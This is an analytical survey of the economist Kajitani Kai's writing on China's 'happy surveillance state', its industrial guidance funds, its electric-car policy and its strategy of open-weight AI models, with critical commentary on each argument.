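Kajitani wanted an objection to surveillance that went beyond finding it creepy, and he did not think Chinese liberals had one. His example was the historian Xu Jilin, who defends universal values and tries to ground them in Confucian thought. Two Japanese critics had attacked Xu from opposite directions. Koyasu Nobukuni thought Xu's "new *tianxia*" (all under heaven) used the language of empire, while Iwata Masayuki complained that Xu ignored the economic advantages Britain and America had when they developed. Kajitani agreed with Iwata on one point, that liberals who leave out the economy have little to say about inequality.

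His first candidate was pragmatism, which he took from a book by Uno. On this view, people learn to live together by trying things, clashing with one another and sometimes getting hurt. If an algorithm works out the best action and everyone follows it, they lose that experience. Kajitani thought such experience could protect a society better than an abstract appeal to human rights. He pointed to Taiwan and South Korea, which had used personal data against the virus. Their citizens had won democracy through long struggles against military rule, and he believed the memory of those struggles stopped their governments from abusing the data.

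In the 2021 article, Kajitani turned to recognition, a term from Hegel that he uses both for people's acceptance of one another and for their attitude to institutions, which they may accept or try to change. He follows the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath and the philosopher Ivan Boldyrev, who argue that institutions work only because people recognise them. In their view, the rewards and penalties that standard economics uses to explain obedience move people only if they already recognise them as part of an institution. Even desires that look natural take shape within institutions. This is a difficulty for utilitarians, who take people's wants as given and add up how far a policy satisfies them. If the state has helped to form those wants, satisfying them counts for less in the state's favour.

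Kajitani then applied the idea to the lockdowns. He wrote that China's containment policy rested on mutual recognition and the institutions built on it, and was not simply forced on people by a dictatorship. His evidence was that nobody in Japan or the West was calling for the same policy, however effective it had proved, since a society's acceptance of a measure matters as much as its effectiveness.

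The contrast between countries supports only part of this. It suggests that Europeans would have refused what the Chinese government did, but it cannot show that the Chinese agreed to it, since they had no safe way of refusing. The critics fell silent as infections dropped and as police detained some of them, and Kajitani's account does not separate the two causes. Hegel's own story of the master and the servant fits the argument poorly, because the master gets no satisfaction from recognition that the servant is not free to withhold. Taiwan and South Korea would have been better examples. People there could sue, protest or vote the government out, so their acceptance of tracking is much stronger evidence of consent.

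### Suzuki's objection and the reply

Suzuki Ken, a specialist in Chinese law, reviewed the 2019 book in the journal *Gendai Chugoku* in 2020. By Kajitani's account, Suzuki gave the book some credit for its call for civic control and its discussion of the camps in Xinjiang, but concluded that it endorsed a dictatorship's drive for total surveillance.

Kajitani answered in the 2021 article with a distinction from Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice*. The approach Sen calls transcendental institutionalism, which he associates with Kant and Rawls, works out what perfectly just institutions would be and measures real societies against them. Sen prefers to compare the conditions people actually live in and ask whether they are improving, for example because a particular injustice has ended. Kajitani placed Suzuki in the first camp, saying the review made sense only if Suzuki's priority was to refuse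 recognition to any system so far from the benchmark. In Kajitani's view, one can condemn injustice in China and also hold that China and the West should discuss the problems they share. He also argued that no universal norms worth aiming at could emerge without mutual recognition.

Kajitani is right that describing a system's appeal is different from endorsing it, and a critic who ignores the appeal will not understand why the system lasts. But he reads Suzuki too narrowly. Someone can reject perfect benchmarks and still think that Chinese surveillance is making life worse, or that a book with "happy" in its title will help the government's case. Sen's method does not show that Kajitani is right either. Comparing people's lives requires information about them, which is why Sen puts great weight on public discussion and a free press. Where the police punish a doctor for giving a warning,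 outsiders cannot easily tell whether things are improving.

The meaning of "recognition" also shifts between recognising the Chinese as partners in a discussion and recognising the legitimacy of their government. Kajitani needs only the first for the dialogue he wants, but Suzuki's complaint, at least as Kajitani reports it, is about the second.

### Later work and the protests of 2022

Kajitani continued the argument in literary and academic journals. His November 2021 essay in the magazine *Gunzo*, on political institutions and "culture", begins with a dispute over graphs by Narita Yusuke of Yale University showing more COVID deaths in more democratic countries. Such comparisons depend on governments counting deaths honestly, and censorship makes their figures harder to check.

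The following year the *Japanese Journal of Comparative Economics* published his paper 「幸福な監視国家」の経済学 ("The Economics of the 'Happy Surveillance State'"), which grew out of a 2021 conference talk. Its subtitle lists industrial policy, surveillance technology and cultural conflict. He had already studied industrial policy in his 2020–22 grant project, which included Guizhou province's big-data policy. In another 2022 article, in *Gendai Chugoku*, he examines how the Communist Party deals with "the absence of the people", a phrase that recalls his quarrel with Wang and Hane.

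The book has had a mixed reception. It won a place in the magazine *Chuo Koron*'s annual awards for paperbacks, and Uno, commenting for the awards, praised its use of European ideas such as civil society and the general will to analyse China. Tabata's survey, which covers dozens of Japanese and foreign books and comes from Kajitani's own university, does not mention it. Tabata observes that hardly anyone praises the surveillance society outright and that Japanese writers on the subject mostly attack the state, so a book that set out to explain why people might like being watched was likely to make them suspicious.

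In late November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, people in several Chinese cities protested against the COVID controls, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the rules. The titles of Kajitani's works from 2023 and 2024 in NII's database, which records only the output of funded projects, deal with property, labour, industrial policy and ownership. None mentions surveillance or the protests.

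Kajitani's idea of recognition is consistent with the protests, because it includes people's demands to change an institution as well as their acceptance of it. On this reading, many Chinese people accepted the controls in 2020 and had stopped accepting them by 2022, when more infectious variants had made lockdowns longer and less effective. But the theory did not predict this change. Censorship had hidden how many people no longer accepted the controls, so an observer who took their silence for recognition would not have noticed the change until the protests began.

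## Innovation, industrial policy and AI: research and commentary since 2020

From April 2020 to March 2023 Kajitani led a research project on how China's private firms have produced many new products despite weak legal protection against the government. Many economists think innovation needs the rule of law, because inventors need courts that will enforce their patents and investors need some assurance that officials will not interfere with a successful company. KAKEN's *Political and economical analysis on Chinese innovation and its social implementation* summarises the project. Kajitani's seven co-investigators included the political scientist Kamo Tomoki and Kawashima Fujio, who studies competition law.

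The team was interested in what it called social experiments through after-the-fact regulation. A company launches a service that no law yet covers, and officials watch what happens before making rules. This lets firms move quickly, but once their business has grown, it can depend on how officials decide to act.

The project team examined Guizhou province's promotion of the big-data industry, a policy of replacing imported digital technology with domestic products, and the government's intellectual property strategy. According to the summary, which gives no figures, the team showed how much such policies had stimulated innovation. Kawashima wrote about the antitrust cases against the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, and later about the penalty imposed on CNKI, a database of academic papers, for abusing its market power. The team also studied China's new intellectual property court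 system.

China therefore has laws and courts that matter to innovators. The rule of law also requires that the law bind the government. A patent court can protect companies from each other without protecting them from the state. The team's planned final product was an English-language book published by Springer.

### Industrial guidance funds

The project's other subject was local government, particularly industrial guidance funds (政府引導基金), which are government-backed funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries. Officials hope that public money will attract private investors, and they also expect a financial return.

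Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami (2022), in *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*, trace the first industrial guidance fund to Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, in 2002. The number of funds rose sharply around 2015, when the government announced its "Made in China 2025" plan for advanced manufacturing. By the end of 2020 there were 1,851 funds, which had reached 5.65 trillion yuan of a combined target of 11.53 trillion. They compare this with the roughly 160 billion yuan that the state spent on industrial subsidies in 2018. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the funds' total built up over many years while the subsidy figure covers only one.

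Some guidance funds are "mother funds" that invest in other funds. Others invest directly in companies, which is more common among district and county funds, and a smaller group pays for infrastructure. In 2018 a White House report led by Peter Navarro, Donald Trump's trade adviser, criticised China's national chip fund as part of a campaign to acquire foreign technology. Some researchers reply that most guidance funds follow commercial logic and invest well outside the priority industries.

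The funds may also be too cautious. Kajitani and his colleagues quote figures on the funds' 2018 investments from *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. About 6% went to companies at the earliest "seed" stage, 19% to start-ups, and nearly three quarters to firms that were already expanding or mature.

To find out what the money did, the three economists compiled a list of more than 3,000 funds set up by 2018 from a Chinese database of private investment. (This exceeds the count of guidance funds above, probably because the list also covers funds in which guidance funds invest.) They matched it with Orbis, an international database of company accounts, to find manufacturers that the funds partly owned and when the investments took place. They then compared these manufacturers with similar ones that had received nothing,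 using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in funded firms) − (change in similar unfunded firms)

For example, if sales grew by 30% in the funded firms and 25% in the others, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points. Subtracting the other firms' growth removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as an economy-wide boom.

Firms' fixed assets and equity capital rose significantly after a fund invested in them. Their sales, employment, labour productivity, debt ratios, return on equity and share of sales spent on research and development did not change significantly. The study found no sign that the firms had become more inventive or efficient.

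The method assumes that the two groups would have developed alike without the investment. Matching makes this more plausible, but a fund manager may know things about a firm that its accounts do not show. Most of the funds were only a few years old, and research can take longer than that to produce results. A statistically insignificant estimate may be too imprecise to detect a modest benefit.

In *中国の産業政策と米中通商摩擦* ("China's Industrial Policy and US–China Trade Friction"), a talk and panel discussion at the Japanese business federation Keidanren in February 2026, Kajitani said that the firms had grown in sales and staff, whereas the paper reports no significant change in either. His main conclusion still matched the paper's. The government funds had mostly added money to deals that other investors had already made, instead of finding promising companies that nobody else had noticed, as venture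 capital is supposed to do. He doubted that the funds helped anyone go "from zero to one". He added that private venture capital had been shrinking since about 2018 or 2019, as American investors withdrew, and that bank loans directed at favoured industries were filling the gap.

### The state inside private firms

In 2021 Kajitani published an essay in *Gaiko* on how an "informational autocracy" (情報独裁国家) governs, with a subtitle on industrial policy and private firms, according to NII. The economists Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman use the English term for governments that stay in power less by terror than by controlling information to convince the public that its rulers are competent. Like the idea of the happy surveillance state, it explains how an authoritarian government can be popular. It also suggests why private firms are a delicate matter for such a government. They produce the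 growth that makes rulers look competent, but the largest also run the platforms people use to exchange information.

In his 2023 review of 高所得時代の中国経済を読み解く ("Understanding the Chinese Economy in the High-Income Era"), a book edited by Marukawa Tomoo and two colleagues, Kajitani explained how the state gains influence over private firms. The book argues that private companies will solve China's problems, with the government in a supporting role. Kajitani thought this left out a growing grey zone between state and private ownership.

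He cited Bai Chong-En and colleagues' study of company registrations. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of all registered capital held by individual owners rose by 22 percentage points, and owners with direct or indirect investment from the state accounted for 19.4 of those points. State firms invest in large private groups, which invest in smaller ones, and the state's reach grows along with the private sector.

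News came out in January 2023 that state investors had acquired "golden shares" in two Alibaba subsidiaries, including the video platform Youku. The shares were only about 1% of each company but carried a board seat and a veto over important decisions. Kajitani saw this as evidence that the mixed ownership his late colleague Kato had called a "vague institution" would last, whereas Marukawa, in his book, expected more transparent arrangements to replace it.

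Kajitani thought state investors were weakening discipline on badly run companies rather than strengthening it. He cited Miura Yuji's finding that more than 90% of the companies with dangerously high debts relative to their profits had some state investment. Banks kept lending to these companies because they assumed the government would step in, and Kajitani feared that private firms with state shareholders would come to take risks as carelessly as state-owned ones. The figure links state investment to weak firms, but the state may have bought into some of them because they were already in trouble.

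### Making a market for electric cars

At Keidanren, Kajitani argued that what he calls "demand-expanding industrial policy" had worked much better than the funds, and gave electric cars as his example. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that the Chinese government gave the industry $230.8 billion in support between 2009 and 2023. Most of it was tax breaks and subsidies for buyers, while about $25 billion went to research and development.

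Buyers could choose among many makes, so the money enlarged the market without favouring one manufacturer. Higher car sales increased demand for batteries and other parts, which are the largest cost in production. New suppliers entered, specialised and cut their costs, cars became cheaper, and more people bought them. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to $4,588 in 2023. Kajitani argued that once this process is under way, costs keep falling without much further help as long as demand can still grow.

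He said something similar can happen without subsidies, as it did with Shenzhen's copycat phones. Small firms make slow electric cars, rather like toy jeeps, for villages and provincial towns. Several makers share the same chassis and buy standard parts, which keeps prices low. City governments can help too, as Shenzhen's did when drone makers gathered there.

The weakness of this model appears when demand stops growing. In a textbook market, some producers make less when the price falls. But if unit costs fall as output rises, each producer has a reason to make more and take customers from its rivals. Kajitani thinks this helps explain "involution" (内巻), the Chinese term for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. In 2025 car makers' sales rose while their profits fell by more than 10%. The government discouraged open price cuts and told manufacturers to pay suppliers within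 60 days. Manufacturers responded by releasing better-equipped new models at the old price, which Kajitani called a "stealth price cut".

### Open technology and Kimi K3

Kajitani turned to AI in *中国の産業競争力と技術のオープン化戦略* ("China's Industrial Competitiveness and Its Strategy of Opening Up Technology"), a briefing that the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, published on 14 October 2026. He began by contrasting the Chinese government's harsh suppression of free speech, especially on its own legitimacy, with the great freedom that private companies have to compete and innovate. Outsiders find it hard to judge Chinese technology fairly, he wrote, because they have to keep both facts in view. He then concentrated on the freedom to use technology that others have developed.

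One of his examples is RISC-V, an open set of the basic instructions that a processor carries out. The British company Arm dominates this field, and American export controls had made it harder for Chinese firms to rely on foreign chip technology. RISC-V helped Chinese chip designers keep working because anyone may use it.

His main example is the open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers had built more than 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world total, and Kajitani writes that nearly all of them had open weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its V3 and R1 models in January 2025. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3. Kajitani noted that it beat Claude Fable 5, the top model from the American company Anthropic, in coding and some other tests.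 Americans began to discuss restricting Chinese models, and companies including Nvidia and Microsoft signed a statement against excessive regulation.

Kajitani argues that openness makes a technology cheaper to adopt and quicker to spread. Users of an open-weight model, for instance, can quantise it, which means storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 at 4 bits, so the quantised version can run on a much cheaper computer. Kajitani thinks openness matters most for "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots, because China can combine this kind of AI with its manufacturing industry. A factory could adapt a model to its own equipment and run it on site without paying a foreign company for every use.

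His comparison with Fable 5 was limited to certain tests, and later measurements show that American companies kept an overall lead. In early December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the October gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These gaps barely weaken Kajitani's argument, because a manufacturer may well prefer a cheap model it can modify to a slightly better closed one.

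Computing power is a more serious limit. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it did not have enough computers to serve them. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot had a commercial reason for openness whatever the government wanted. AIthropology Lab pointed out in September 2026, after China's leader, Xi Jinping, had proposed an open-source AI zone for the BRICS group of emerging economies, that users still need those machines. A country can download a model freely and still depend on others for chips, data centres and the knowledge needed to train the next one.

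### Beijing's conditions for openness

Kajitani believes that the Chinese government sees open technology as essential to its industrial strategy. He cites Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in which Xi promoted open source and objected to the United States taking the lead in setting rules for AI. He also cites a report by the Chinese open-source alliance Kaiyuanshe, which describes government support coordinated across several ministries.

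Xi's speech was more guarded than this suggests. Webster (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) notes that the first of his four main points was openness and the second was security and control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. In July, Shen (*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026) had already reported warnings from policy analysts that tighter rules might be close.

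On 16 October, two days after Kajitani's briefing appeared, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites or apps. The exemption supports Kajitani's view that Beijing values openness. But even a simplified licence lets officials decide which future models companies may release, so the free use of technology would depend on official permission, much as business in the grey zone does.

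### Whether other countries lose

In the 2023 review, Kajitani discussed Marukawa's complaint that people in Japan and elsewhere think about China's growth in zero-sum terms. In 2021 China's national income per head was $12,438, about 2% short of the high-income level, yet few people outside China noticed or welcomed it. Marukawa argues that China, as a huge market and a cheap supplier, should benefit the whole world. He finds zero-sum thinking in Beijing too, especially over territory. Kajitani did not dispute this argument and instead criticised the book for neglecting state capital. In 2020, however, he had published an article on Chinese aid and "premature deindustrialisation" in emerging economies, the worry that poorer countries may lose their factories before they become rich.

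Watanabe Mariko, who reviewed the Zhou Qiren collection, gives the opposing case in *中国の産業政策と経済摩擦* ("China's Industrial Policy and Economic Friction"). She draws on Japanese economists who studied their country's industrial policy in the 1980s. Government support can be justified when an industry has to learn and grow before it becomes efficient. But if costs fall with scale, countries compete over the size of their subsidies and supply chains, and one of them may take all the gains from scale. Watanabe calls this an international market failure and wants international rules to prevent it. She thinks Chinese policymakers have learned only the part of the theory that justifies support.

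Kajitani's account of electric cars gives her argument some support, because it relies on the same falling costs. Foreign buyers gain from cheaper cars, but foreign manufacturers may never grow large enough to compete. Turkey, Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada have all raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars since 2023. At the Keidanren event, however, Ding Ke of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies said that Chinese cars sell abroad for roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times their price at home. These prices do not fit the usual definition of dumping, which is selling abroad for less than at home, although subsidies can harm competitors without dumping.

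Kajitani follows the dispute in 中国動態 ("China Trends"), a shared column in the business magazine *Toyo Keizai*. His articles for the magazine have also covered Chinese programmers' fight to keep hold of their skills amid fears that AI will take jobs, and the burden of Xi's centralisation on local governments. In his column of 12 November 2026, he reported an OECD estimate that subsidies accounted for 59% of the growth in China's world market share this century. He also discussed an IMF report of 30 September. The IMF divides productivity growth into improvements within each sector and gains from moving labour and capital to sectors that can use them better. It estimates that industrial policy has made misallocation between sectors about 24% worse than it would otherwise have been.

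The IMF's estimate does not mean that the policy has made China 24% poorer. It is also compatible with large improvements within a favoured sector, such as the falling cost of batteries, and so with Kajitani's account of electric cars. The column contrasts the report with the views of Chinese scholars who object to rejecting industrial policy in principle. According to its headline, the friction between China and the West does not come from different values.

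Open models raise a different objection, since foreigners receive the technology itself. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American companies that use Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The Republican chairs of two House committees consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, has warned that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape", as Krywko reports. The evidence of harm is firmer for crime. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that British officials had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, with some attackers using cheap open models. They said ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.
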